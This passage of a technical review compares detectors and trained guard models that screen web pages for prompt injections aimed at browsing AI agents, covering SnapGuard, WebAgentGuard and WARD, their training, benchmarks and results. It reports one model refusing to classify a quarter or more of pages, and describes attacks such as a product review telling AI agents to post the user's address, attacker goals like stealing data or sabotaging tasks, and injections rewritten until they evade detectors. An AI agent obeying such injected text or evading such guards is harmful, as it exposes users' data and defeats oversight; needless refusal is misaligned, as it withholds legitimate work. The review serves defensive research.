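| PromptArmor, VPI-Bench | 79.9% | 7.5% | 76% to 78% |
| DataSentinel, EIA | 100% | 56.7% | 2% |
| DataSentinel, VPI-Bench | 20.8% | 0% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe, EIA | 25.7% | 94.8% | not tested |
| BrowseSafe, VPI-Bench | 89.6% | 0% | not tested |

The studies also selected different cases from each set, so the form of the input may not explain all the differences. Still, BrowseSafe does well on VPI-Bench and poorly on EIA in one study, and the reverse in another. A developer who picks a text detector from a published ranking should therefore test it again on the exact text the agent will receive.

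Even with text recognition added, these detectors missed most attacks in screenshots. Du and colleagues tested them on eight groups of attacks from WAInjectBench. Average recall was 29% for PromptArmor, 7% for Prompt Guard and 2% each for DataSentinel and known-answer detection. PromptArmor did well on VPI-Bench, where the page spells out the malicious task, but it found none of the pop-ups, WebInject pages or altered product images. Text recognition is little help when the attack is in an altered picture or a misleading button with an ordinary-looking label.

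The recognition step was also slow. DeepSeek-OCR, the model Du and colleagues used for it, took an average of 78.69 seconds per image. Their own detector uses Tesseract, a lightweight recognition program, and reads each screenshot twice in about 1.8 seconds. A faster tool would therefore remove the delay, but it would not supply the missing evidence.

### SnapGuard: texture and keywords

The SnapGuard detector combines a measurement of the screenshot's texture with a search for suspicious words. It needs no large model or graphics processor.

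The texture measurement, which Du and colleagues call the visual stability indicator, starts from the gradient ∇x at each pixel of a greyscale screenshot x. The gradient's magnitude, ‖∇x‖, says how sharply the brightness changes at that point. It is zero in a blank area and large at the edge of a letter. The indicator is the variance of these magnitudes over the whole image,

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²,

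where E means the average over all pixels.

For an image of four pixels with gradient magnitudes of 0, 20, 100 and 180, the average of the squares is 10,700 and the square of the average is 75² = 5,625, so the difference, φ, is 5,075. A plainer image with magnitudes of 0, 0, 0 and 100 gives 2,500 − 625 = 1,875. SnapGuard treats a value below 4,450 as suspicious, so it would pass the first image and flag the second. Du and colleagues chose the threshold so that at most 5% of benign screenshots would fall below it.

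SnapGuard makes faint text legible before searching it, by inverting only the pixels brighter than 240 on the scale from 0 to 255. Letters with a brightness of 230 are almost invisible on a white background of 255, but the inversion changes the background to 0 and leaves the letters at 230, so they stand out. Tesseract reads both the original and the inverted image. SnapGuard then uses fixed patterns to search the combined text for four kinds of cue: prompts to interact, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions. When Du and colleagues replaced these patterns with the language model Llama 3 8B, recall fell from 66% to 37% and the false positive rate doubled to 18%.

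On the WAInjectBench images, SnapGuard's results were close to those of GPT-4o with a detection prompt:

| | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 1.81 s |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 14.50 s |

SnapGuard has two weaknesses that its averages don't show. Its false positive rate was 4% on separate images containing text but 14% on benign screenshots, which are what an agent receives. Its recall was only 13% on screenshots from VWA-Adv, the attack that alters product pictures. The speed advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues timed a complete step of a Browser-Use agent with GPT-4o at 6.03 seconds, less than half the time Du and colleagues measured for a single verdict.

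A more basic doubt is that low variance may just indicate a plain page, not an attack. Du and colleagues argue that malicious content smooths out local detail. They show two benign images with values of about 17,000 and two malicious ones with values of 457 and 2,672. But these are different pages, and a sparse login form would score low even without an attack. The indicator does help on this test set, since removing it lowers recall from 66% to 49% and the false positive rate only from 9% to 5%. But that would also happen if the malicious pages in the set were plainer than the benign ones.

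The WebInject results suggest that SnapGuard may flag pages because they are plain. It flagged 53% of those screenshots, while prompted GPT-4o flagged none. The attack's changes to the pixels are so faint that they are unlikely to lower a detailed page's value from 17,000 to below 4,450. The flagged pages probably already had low values, or contained words that matched a pattern, before the attack.

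Measuring each page before and after the attack would settle the question, but Du and colleagues don't report such measurements. Suitable data exist. Wang and colleagues collected the clean originals of 712 WebInject pages, and *BrowseSafe++* has a clean screenshot for every attacked one. Cao and colleagues wanted to include SnapGuard in their comparison but found no public code for it.

### General models with a detection prompt

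Developers can give a general model a description of prompt injection, the user's task and the page, and ask whether the page contains an attack. Early results were mediocre. In Chen and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o found 40.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

The low recall may partly be due to differing definitions of an attack. Chen and colleagues made their malicious pages by inserting instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a general dataset for training language models, at random positions. Many of these instructions are harmless requests, and a model that only counts attempts to cause damage as attacks could reasonably let them pass. GPT-4o did much better on attacks with an obvious victim, detecting 78.43% of the VPI-Bench cases and 93.07% of the EIA cases. Most attacks succeeded against the Browser-Use agent on its own, but with GPT-4o as a guard, the success rate fell to between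 15.8% and 22.8%, depending on the site.

Newer models are considerably better. On WARD-Test, which is not directly comparable with the earlier test set, GPT-5.4 found 92.07% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 97.40%. Claude's precision was 85.49%, because it flagged about one benign page in six. Of the commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance between finding attacks and avoiding false alarms, but it may have had an advantage because Cao and colleagues used the same model to write the injected text. General models that accept images also detected the screenshot-only pop-ups, on which the text detectors had performed at about chance level. GPT-5.4 found 99.59% of them with a precision of 98.23%.

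*BrowseSafe++*, the most recent comparison, tested 16 models on 18,350 pages in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models, between 91.30% and 91.55% depending on the form of the page text, but it flagged about one in seven benign pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of benign pages but missed more attacks. Its accuracy on HTML implies a recall of about 80%. General models have improved, but they still trade off missed attacks against false alarms.

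Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25% to 30% of the pages. If the guard's software flags every page that Fable refused, the false positive rate is 20% to 24%. The rate is 6.5% to 8.8% if only the pages it answered are counted.

*BrowseSafe++* also has evidence that a separate check is worthwhile even if the guard and the agent are the same model. It compared each model's verdict on a page with what the model did when working on the user's task there. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. Recognising an injection and declining to follow it are apparently separate abilities, so a model used as a guard can catch injections that it would follow as an agent.

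### What is left for a small guard to improve

Recent general models detect fixed attacks well, so low recall is no longer a good reason to build a dedicated guard, but cost is. *BrowseSafe++* reports that checking 1,000 pages costs $18.95 to $180.61 with frontier models and about $0.18 with its own small text detector on a rented graphics processor. At one check per step, a 20-step task would cost $0.38 to $3.61 with frontier models and less than half a cent with the small detector. Speed and false alarms also matter, and the best small detectors now raise fewer false alarms than most general models.

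Resistance to manipulation is harder to judge. Cao and colleagues had an attacking model, GPT-5.1, repeatedly rewrite text injections based on how each detector responded. They used 1,700 samples from tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions, none involving web pages. On average, the attacks got past PromptArmor and Prompt Guard in 92% of samples and past DataSentinel in 46%. PromptArmor is a general model with a detection prompt, so its failure suggests that other general models used this way may also be vulnerable. But Cao and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-5.4 or Claude, and a stronger model might withstand more rewrites.

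If a small guard model has any of these advantages, they must come from its training rather than its size. Cao and colleagues prompted Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the model from which BrowseSafe-Guard was trained, without further training. It found 73.7% of the attacks in WARD-Test but also flagged 36.9% of the benign pages.

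## How does a guard that reasons over text and screenshot work?

WebAgentGuard, a reasoning guard that Chen and colleagues built, reads the page text and the screenshot and writes out an analysis before it gives a label. Its two versions are based on Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, general vision-language models with about four and eight billion parameters. Almost all of its ability comes from training. With only a detection prompt, the 4B base model found 17.2% of the malicious pages in the project's test set and the 8B model found 6.4%. After training, they found 96.8% and 98.4%.

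### Guard and agent side by side

At each step, the software sends the user's instruction, the screenshot and the processed HTML to the agent and the guard at the same time. The agent works out its next action while the guard examines the page, and neither sees the other's output. A piece of software called the action gateway waits for both results and then applies this rule:

eₜ₊₁ = T(eₜ, aₜ) if gₜ = 1, or if gₜ = 0 and hₜ = 1;

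eₜ₊₁ = END otherwise.

T(eₜ, aₜ) is the page that results from carrying out action aₜ on page eₜ. The signal gₜ is 1 if the guard permits the action and 0 if it suspects an injection. The decision hₜ is 1 if the user approves an action that the gateway has held back. END stops the task.

Suppose the agent has read the laptop-bag review and proposes typing the address into the question box. If the guard has labelled the page malicious, the gateway holds the action and asks the user. If the user refuses, the task ends and they don't get the price either. If they approve, the agent posts the address, even though the guard labelled the page correctly. If the guard has labelled the page benign, the gateway lets the agent post the address without asking the user.

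The guard evaluates the page rather than the agent's proposed action, so the gateway would also hold back a harmless action, such as reporting the price, if the page contained an injection. A guard that evaluated actions would have to wait for the agent to propose one, so the two models could not run in parallel. Running them in parallel avoids a delay only if the guard finishes first, which a later section examines. The guard also receives only one page at a time, whereas the agent retains earlier steps, so an attack spread over several pages that each look harmless would be hard to detect.

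The guard also has no task to finish, which is why Chen and colleagues use a separate model instead of relying on the agent to spot attacks.

The paper's formula for the guard, gₜ = G(obₜ), includes only the observation. The training formula, system diagram and guard's prompt also include the user's instruction I, so the short formula is probably a simplification. Without the instruction, the guard, like SnapGuard, could not tell that a request for an address fits a purchase but not a price comparison.

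### Training pages written by GPT-5

Real web pages are hard to collect in bulk and to control, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the pages. Each request combined a topic with a visual style. The 164 topics came from Similarweb, a company that ranks websites by traffic, and included poker and dentistry. GPT-5 supplied the 230 styles, which included corporate dashboards, medieval parchment and pixel art. It wrote 20 pages per topic, or 3,280 in all, and a user instruction for each page. The researchers checked five pages per topic to confirm that they were harmless.

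To make a malicious version, the researchers added one of the Alpaca instructions described earlier at a random position, then took a new screenshot that showed the added text. They kept the same user instruction as in the benign version.

| Set | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 938 | 983 | 1,921 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,675 | 1,779 | 3,454 |
| Test | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

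As with BrowseSafe-Guard's paired pages, the guard cannot succeed by recognising a topic or a style. But only the malicious pages contain an insertion, so the guard can still succeed by spotting any text that looks out of place. An Alpaca instruction inserted at a random point on a page about dentistry usually looks out of place. The laptop-bag instruction would be harder to spot, because it sits in a review and begins with a remark about the zip. Cao and colleagues later removed this shortcut from their own data by also inserting harmless text into benign pages.

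The user's instruction does not affect the label in this training data either. No page appears with both a task that makes its content acceptable and one that makes it unacceptable, so the guard can label every training page correctly without using the instruction it receives.

Every training attack appears in both the HTML and the screenshot, so the guard never has to find an attack that is present in only one of them, such as lettering in a photograph or text hidden in the code. This training does not show that the guard can detect an attack from the HTML or the screenshot alone.

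### Learning to imitate GPT-5's analysis

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Each input consists of the user's instruction, the processed HTML and the screenshot. The desired output is a written analysis followed by a verdict, each inside its own pair of tags. The verdict is "positive" if the page contains an injection and "negative" if it does not.

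GPT-5 wrote these analyses, known as reasoning traces. It received each page with the correct label and a prompt to reason as though it did not have the label. Chen and colleagues then discarded traces that gave the label away or ended in the wrong verdict.

Cao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they trained their own guard, WARD. Their trace-writing model, Gemini 3 Flash, first judges the page without seeing the label. An evaluator checks the model's verdict and the location it gives for the injection against the correct answers. If either is wrong, the model gets a hint and tries again. Cao and colleagues argue that this makes the reasoning depend more on the page and less on the known answer. Neither project tested whether the way it produced traces affected the finished guard.

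Fine-tuning minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | Iᵢ, Tᵢ, Sᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the desired output for example i, and P_θ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to that output. A language model assigns this probability token by token. For an output of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss would be 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02. Training adjusts the parameters to raise these probabilities, and tokens with low probabilities contribute most to the loss.

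The verdict is a tiny part of the output, which Cao and colleagues later measured at an average of about 400 to 470 tokens per page for the finished guards. The loss weights each token of the analysis the same as a token of the verdict, so this stage mostly trains the model to write like GPT-5.

### Reinforcement learning from right and wrong verdicts

The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers the model writes for the same input. WebAgentGuard writes five answers per page. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it has the required format and the correct label, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its analysis.

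The rewards are then converted into advantages, which measure how good each answer is relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the guard generates five answers for the laptop-bag page. Three are well formed and flag the page. The fourth labels it benign, and the fifth flags it but omits a required tag. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each successful answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.82, and each failed answer gets (0 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ −1.22. Training makes the first three answers more likely and the other two less likely, even though the fifth answer's verdict was right.

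| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a 1 | Advantage of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.49 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A single success among failures gets a large advantage, so the model learns a lot from a rare correct answer. When all five rewards are equal, it learns nothing, because each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero instead of undefined.

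Training then maximises

J = average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a successful answer that has become 1.5 times as likely counts as only 1.2 times as likely, so making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from the reference model π_ref, which here is the model after SFT.

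When Chen and colleagues skipped SFT and applied only reinforcement learning to the 8B model, its accuracy on their test set stayed at 53.20%. They report that the untrained model did not reliably produce the required format, so its answers earned no reward. With no difference in reward between answers, the advantage was zero.

The formatting problem explains the unchanged score better than the model's tendency to call pages benign does. That tendency would have produced few useful groups even with perfect formatting, because a model that passes nearly everything gets five 1s on a benign page and five 0s on a malicious one. But the untrained 8B model flagged 6.4% of the malicious test pages, so at least some groups should have contained both 1s and 0s.

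### What each stage added

Chen and colleagues tested each stage separately and in combination. The table gives accuracy on their own test set and recall on VPI-Bench.

| Training | 4B, own test set | 4B, VPI-Bench | 8B, own test set | 8B, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.20% | 40.52% | 53.20% | 42.16% |
| SFT only | 99.20% | 84.97% | 99.20% | 84.31% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 91.00% | 73.53% | 53.20% | 42.16% |
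| Both | 98.20% | 85.95% | 99.20% | 87.58% |

Nearly all of the guard's performance comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After further training with reinforcement learning, the 4B model judged ten fewer of the 1,000 test pages correctly and three more of VPI-Bench's 306 cases. The 8B model gained ten cases on VPI-Bench and did not improve on the test set. These results are weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning improves generalisation to unfamiliar pages. A gain of ten cases could be chance, and because VPI-Bench has no benign pages, a guard can also raise its score there by flagging more pages of every kind.

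The second stage probably added so little because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. After SFT, the guard was already right on 99.2% of the test pages. If it did equally well on the reinforcement learning pages, at most about 4% of the five-answer groups would be mixed (1 − 0.992⁵ ≈ 0.039), or about 140 of the 3,454 pages on the first pass. Harder pages would have produced more mixed groups, and Cao and colleagues later applied GRPO to attacks that had already got past their guard.

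More surprisingly, reinforcement learning alone raised the 4B model from 58.20% to 91.00% without training on any traces from GPT-5. Once a model can produce the format, labels and its own attempts are enough for most of the improvement on this test set. GPT-5's traces still helped, since supervised fine-tuning on them alone reached 99.20%.

### Results on the test set and with live agents

On its own test set, the finished 8B guard missed 8 of 500 malicious pages and flagged none of the 500 benign ones, for a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 100%. The 4B guard missed 16 and wrongly flagged two. The test pages came from the same process as the training pages and contained the same kind of inserted instruction, so these figures show only that the guards learned the task they were given. The next section examines how they handle other kinds of attack.

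Chen and colleagues ran the live-agent tests on VPI-Bench using Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Browser-Use with Gemini 2.0 Pro. The table gives the attack success rate for each site and defence.

| Agent and site | No defence | Warning in system prompt | GPT-4o as guard | WebAgentGuard 4B | WebAgentGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Amazon | 31.7% | 42.2% | 10.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
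| Claude, Booking | 36.7% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Claude, BBC | 16.7% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser-Use, Amazon | 96.5% | 93.0% | 22.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser-Use, Booking | 84.2% | 86.0% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Browser-Use, BBC | 84.2% | 86.0% | 21.1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o stopped most of the attacks on Browser-Use without any special training as a guard. This fits the earlier finding from *BrowseSafe++* that a model can recognise injections it would follow as an agent, although here the agent was a different model from the guard.

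The table covers only three of VPI-Bench's five platforms. Cao and colleagues later published results for the other two, the imitation Messenger and email sites, where between 5.2% and 13.3% of attacks succeeded with WebAgentGuard in place, depending on the agent and the guard's size. On those sites the attack arrives as one message among others, a setting that WebAgentGuard's training pages did not reproduce. WebAgentGuard is therefore less effective across the full benchmark than its near-perfect record on the first three platforms suggests.

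Both agents ran on models from early 2025. A current agent would probably resist more attacks without a guard, so adding one would produce a smaller drop. The 0% results presumably also depend on nobody approving an action after the guard has flagged the page, although the gateway's rule allows such approval. A guard that flagged every page would also score 0%, so these results mean little without the false positive rates, which a later section covers.

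### Does the written reasoning help?

Chen and colleagues attribute WebAgentGuard's performance to its "reasoning-enhanced training pipeline". Their ablation does not test this claim, because every trained version writes an analysis before its verdict. The large gain from SFT could come from the reasoning traces, the 1,921 correct labels, or both.

A direct test of whether the reasoning traces help would be to train the same Qwen3-VL model on the same pages without the traces, so that it learned to output only the label. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues ran this test. Cao and colleagues credit the traces with helping WARD to recognise subtle attacks, but their ablation varies the sources of the training pages and the stages of training while keeping the reasoning throughout.

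WARD detects attacks better than WebAgentGuard and writes only about 130 to 150 tokens per page, roughly a third as many. Long analyses are evidently not necessary, but this comparison does not settle the question either, because WARD also trained on more than 30 times as many pages.

#### When the guard changes its mind

Chen and colleagues show two cases in which the 8B guard identified the injection early in its analysis but later failed to account for it. In one, the user wanted affordable glasses, and the page offered a script for finding low prices. The guard reasoned that the script supported the user's request and labelled the page benign. The user's instruction should help the guard detect a mismatch, but here it led the guard to treat the attack as legitimate.

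The reasoning may have led the guard from the right answer to the wrong one, or the guard may have been leaning towards "benign" all along and produced an analysis to match. The text alone cannot show which happened. It would help to rerun the guard on these pages, cut off its analysis after the first mention of the injection, and ask for a verdict there. Two hand-picked cases also cannot show how common the problem is.

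#### Comparisons from text moderation

The missing experiment has been done for a related task, text moderation, which means deciding whether a user's request or a model's reply is harmful. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same Llama model, with 1.24 billion parameters, on the same 127,465 examples in two ways. One version wrote a reasoning trace and then a verdict, and the other wrote only the verdict. Their average F1 scores over three runs were 81.35 and 81.42, so the reasoning made no measurable difference. On a second, smaller model, T5, removing the reasoning raised the score from 72.97 to 80.02, though Na gives that result less weight because T5 may be prone to errors when generating long outputs.

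Na argues that a guard that reasons over text and screenshots decides first and justifies the decision afterwards. When the guard wrote new reasoning for the same input several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that used its reasoning to work out the answer would also tend to reach the same one each time. For a stronger test, Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of its reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The classifier's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

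The way researchers produce traces may encourage this. Na points out that the traces in the moderation data were written to support a label that was already known. GPT-5's traces for WebAgentGuard were written the same way, so a model trained on them could learn to do the same.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found something similar in models' own decisions to answer or refuse a request, rather than in a guard's verdicts. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the models made the same decision with reasoning on as with it off.

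Detecting web injection may need reasoning more than moderation does. Na found that the first 512 tokens of a conversation were enough for a good moderation score, and expects reasoning to help more where a decision takes several steps. Na lists moderation of combined text and images as untested. A web guard has to work out what the user wants, find instructions to do something else, and check them against the screenshot. Reasoning could help with any of these tasks.

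*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) studied a task closer to prompt injection. It compared general models from several companies as detectors of malicious prompts, with and without their built-in reasoning. Every model had a higher F1 score without reasoning. But the reasoning was short, limited to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and set to low effort for GPT models. Unlike WebAgentGuard, these models had not been trained on reasoning for this task.

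#### Reasoning and strict limits on false alarms

Average scores can also hide poor recall at low false-positive rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers for unsafe text and for unsupported claims, with and without reasoning. Unlike Na, they found that reasoning usually improved accuracy. But when they allowed a fine-tuned safety classifier to flag at most 1% of benign inputs, its recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

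To impose such a limit, a developer flags an input only if the probability that the model assigns to the label "unsafe" is above a threshold. This works if wrong verdicts tend to have lower probabilities than right ones. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1, including those of wrong verdicts. In one example, the model gave a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. A threshold high enough to exclude such errors also excludes many correct detections.

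That example suggests that the verdict is not always settled before the reasoning begins. Reasoning probably changes only a minority of verdicts, sometimes for the worse. For a web guard, the errors at strict thresholds matter because most pages an agent visits are benign. Chen and colleagues report only yes-or-no labels, so their results do not show whether WebAgentGuard becomes overconfident in the same way.

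#### Keeping the benefit without the text

A guard might also learn from written reasoning without writing any when it is in use. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes CoLaGuard, a guard that first trains on written explanations and then learns to compress them into internal steps that produce no text. The explanations give it more to learn from than a label alone, and users don't have to wait for it to write an explanation.

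A related guard, LR-Guard, learned from ARBITER, a guard that does write out its reasoning. According to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in two of three tests on familiar data and four of six on unfamiliar data. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which introduced ARBITER, had already observed that reasoning guards do not consistently beat other guards.

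These guards classify text conversations, so they show only that the approach is worth trying on web pages. A fair comparison would need three versions of one guard: one trained on labels alone, one trained on traces but answering directly, and one that writes out its analysis. It would also need harder pages than those in WebAgentGuard's own test set, where an accuracy of 99.2% is too high to reveal a difference between the versions.

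#### Explanations for the user

The guard's written reasoning could be useful even if it never improved a verdict, because the gateway sometimes asks the user to decide. An explanation that points to the suspicious review lets the user check it, which is harder with only a warning.

A guard's explanation helps the user only if it is accurate. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found that guards that judge text and images together can reach a correct verdict but give an unreliable explanation, such as one that misdescribes the image. On the laptop-bag page, the guard might correctly flag the page but blame the product photograph. A user who looked at the photograph and found nothing wrong could then approve the action, which would post the address.

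## Do the guards recognise attacks on unfamiliar sites?

WebAgentGuard achieved 98.4% recall on pages that GPT-5 wrote using the same method as for the training pages. In real use, an agent visits sites that the guard has never seen, where attackers choose their own wording and placement. Researchers try to predict how well a guard will detect these attacks by running an out-of-domain test, which uses sites and attack types that differ from those in the training data.

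Simple detectors do badly on attacks they were not trained on. WAInjectBench trained a small text classifier on half the samples from one attack, then tested it on the other half and on every other attack. After training on WASP, the classifier caught 90% of the remaining WASP texts and none of the texts from any other attack, which shows that a detector can learn the wording of one attack without learning anything more general. An image classifier trained on EIA screenshots also caught some WASP and VPI-Bench attacks, but it flagged about 11% of benign screenshots. These classifiers are much simpler than a fine-tuned vision-language model, so a guard like WebAgentGuard may generalise better.

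WARD, the later guard from largely the same team as WebAgentGuard, is designed to avoid this by training on a larger and more varied set of pages.

### Recorded pages and simulated platforms

Cao and colleagues built their training data from two sources. For the first, which they call the overlay branch, they took the 50 most visited addresses in each of Similarweb's 21 categories and kept 808 after filtering. They generated five harmless tasks for each address, had a Browser-Use agent carry them out for up to 100 steps, and recorded the HTML and screenshot at every step. They then added text to the recorded pages as an interface element, such as a banner, notification or pop-up.

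Overlays cannot reproduce a malicious email in an inbox or a malicious comment in a discussion. A native branch covers these cases with 20 simulated platforms for email, messaging, shopping, social media and collaborative work, each with 20 harmless tasks. The added text appears where users and sellers normally write, such as messages, posts, comments and product descriptions. The instruction in the laptop-bag review is an attack of this kind.

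The researchers divided the data by site, so the test pages never come from a site that the guard saw in training.

| Set | Real addresses | Simulated platforms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-Base | 709 | 10 | First training stage |
| WARD-Seed | 49 | 4 | Later training against adaptive attacks |
| WARD-Test | 50 | 6 | Testing |

WARD-Base has 177,585 samples, of which 86,783 are malicious and 90,802 benign. Every malicious sample has one of six goals:

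- to steal the user's information;
- to make the agent take an unauthorised action;
- to make it produce content that breaks a policy;
- to trigger a single wrong step in the interface, such as a click;
- to alter the agent's memory;
- to make it do the user's task badly.

The researchers prepared 100 specific versions of each of the first five goals. A language model derives the sixth goal from the user's task, because sabotaging a price comparison requires different text from sabotaging a hotel booking.

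Each sample also has a location label: HTML, screenshot, both or none. WebAgentGuard's training attacks all appeared in both the HTML and the screenshot, whereas WARD also trains on attacks that appear in only one. That could help, because whether text or screenshots worked better for detection in WAInjectBench depended on the attack. PromptArmor flagged under 1% of the pop-up texts, while GPT-4o flagged 75% of the pop-up screenshots. For EIA attacks with explicit instructions, PromptArmor flagged 92% of the texts and GPT-4o flagged 78% of the screenshots.

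### Harmless text in the same place

In WebAgentGuard's data, only the malicious pages contained an insertion, so a guard could learn to flag any insertion, harmful or not. Cao and colleagues prevent this by pairing each malicious sample with a benign version that has harmless text in the same position.

A vision-language model writes the text p for both versions:

p ~ VLM(H₀, S₀, I, g, c, ℓ) for the malicious version;

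p ~ VLM(H₀, S₀, I, c, ℓ) for the benign twin.

H₀ and S₀ are the recorded HTML and screenshot, and I is the user's instruction. The channel c is the form the text takes, such as a banner or a comment, and ℓ is where it appears. The two lines differ only in the attacker's goal g. The model writes three candidates at different settings of temperature, which controls how varied its output is, and the software picks one at random.

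On the laptop-bag page, the malicious version of the review would contain an instruction for AI systems to post the user's address, and the twin might contain a tip about cleaning the bag. Both have added text in the same place, so the guard has to judge what the text is meant to do. When the software adds text only to a screenshot, the screenshot no longer matches the HTML. The same mismatch occurs in the twin, so the guard can't use it to identify the malicious version.

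The researchers also varied the insertions' appearance, using 193 font styles and thousands of background images, so that the guard would not depend on a particular look.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the inserted text for both versions, so the guard could still learn how Gemini phrases an attack rather than what makes text an attack. This would not show up on WARD-Test, whose text comes from the same process, but it could show up on the outside test sets, because other people and models wrote their attacks.

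It is also unclear how much the twins contribute, because Cao and colleagues did not train a version of WARD without them. WebAgentGuard was trained without twins, yet it does not seem to flag every insertion. Its 8B version wrongly flagged only 19 of the 1,500 benign pages in WARD-Test, the same number as WARD's larger version (both counts are calculated from the published recall and precision). However, the harmless text in WARD-Test fits its page, whereas the Alpaca instructions in WebAgentGuard's training data usually did not, so WebAgentGuard could still be reacting to off-topic text.

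### Four outputs

WARD has two versions, based on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, both much smaller than WebAgentGuard. It is first trained by supervised fine-tuning on one pass through WARD-Base, with the same kind of loss as WebAgentGuard. Two later stages, covered in the next section, address attacks on the guard itself and attackers who adapt to it.

For each page, the guard writes four things in a fixed order: its reasoning, the attacker's goal in one sentence, the location of the injection and the label. On the laptop-bag page, a correct answer would describe the suspicious review, say that the attacker wants the user's address disclosed, and label the page malicious. The correct location is "both" if the review is on screen and "html" if the agent has not yet scrolled down to it.

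The prompt on Cao and colleagues' project page defines a malicious page as one whose content is meant to divert the agent from the user's task. It classes promotional text, disclaimers and interface elements as benign unless they are meant to manipulate the agent. For a benign page, the goal and location are both "none", even if the page is a twin with inserted text.

The reasoning in the training examples comes from the loop of attempts and hints described in the previous section. The evaluator requires the correct label and location but does not require an exact match for the goal, because Gemini could phrase it correctly in many ways. Once the label and location are right, the software combines the accepted reasoning with the true goal, location and label to make the training example. A page that Gemini first misjudged can therefore still enter the training data, which is useful because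 a guard most needs to learn difficult attacks.

### Results on the test sets

Chen and colleagues tested WebAgentGuard on three external test sets. The 8B version detected 90.18% of the attacks in the pop-up set, 87.58% in VPI-Bench and 93.71% in EIA. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the first two but worse on EIA, where GPT-4.1 detected 97.39%. Only the pop-up set includes benign pages. WebAgentGuard's precision on that set was 91.31%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the benign pages.

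Cao and colleagues then tested both guards on WARD-Test and four outside test sets. The table gives the guards' recall, with an untrained model and a strong general model for comparison.

| Guard | WARD-Test | Pop-up | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B, untrained | 73.67% | 74.31% | 78.71% | 67.65% | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 97.40% | 99.70% | 100% | 95.42% | 100% |
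| WebAgentGuard 4B | 78.40% | 37.55% | 95.47% | 89.54% | 50.00% |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | 85.20% | 76.14% | 84.72% | 78.10% | 58.33% |
| WARD 0.8B | 99.60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WARD 2B | 99.67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious pages in the set | 1,500 | 2,682 | 1,414 | 306 | 84 |

On WARD-Test, the 0.8B version of WARD missed six attacks and wrongly flagged 14 benign pages. The 2B version missed five and wrongly flagged 19. On the pop-up set, which also has 2,682 benign pages, the 0.8B version wrongly flagged one page and the 2B version wrongly flagged five.

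WebAgentGuard's results vary much more. The 4B version found most of the EIA attacks but just over a third of the pop-ups. Neither version did well on WASP, which uses GitLab issues and Reddit posts, a setting the GPT-5 training pages did not imitate.

WARD gains almost all of its ability on these sets in the first training stage. After that stage, the 0.8B version missed seven pop-ups and four VPI-Bench cases but caught every EIA and WASP attack. Each version reached 100% on all four outside sets only after the last stage.

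#### With working agents

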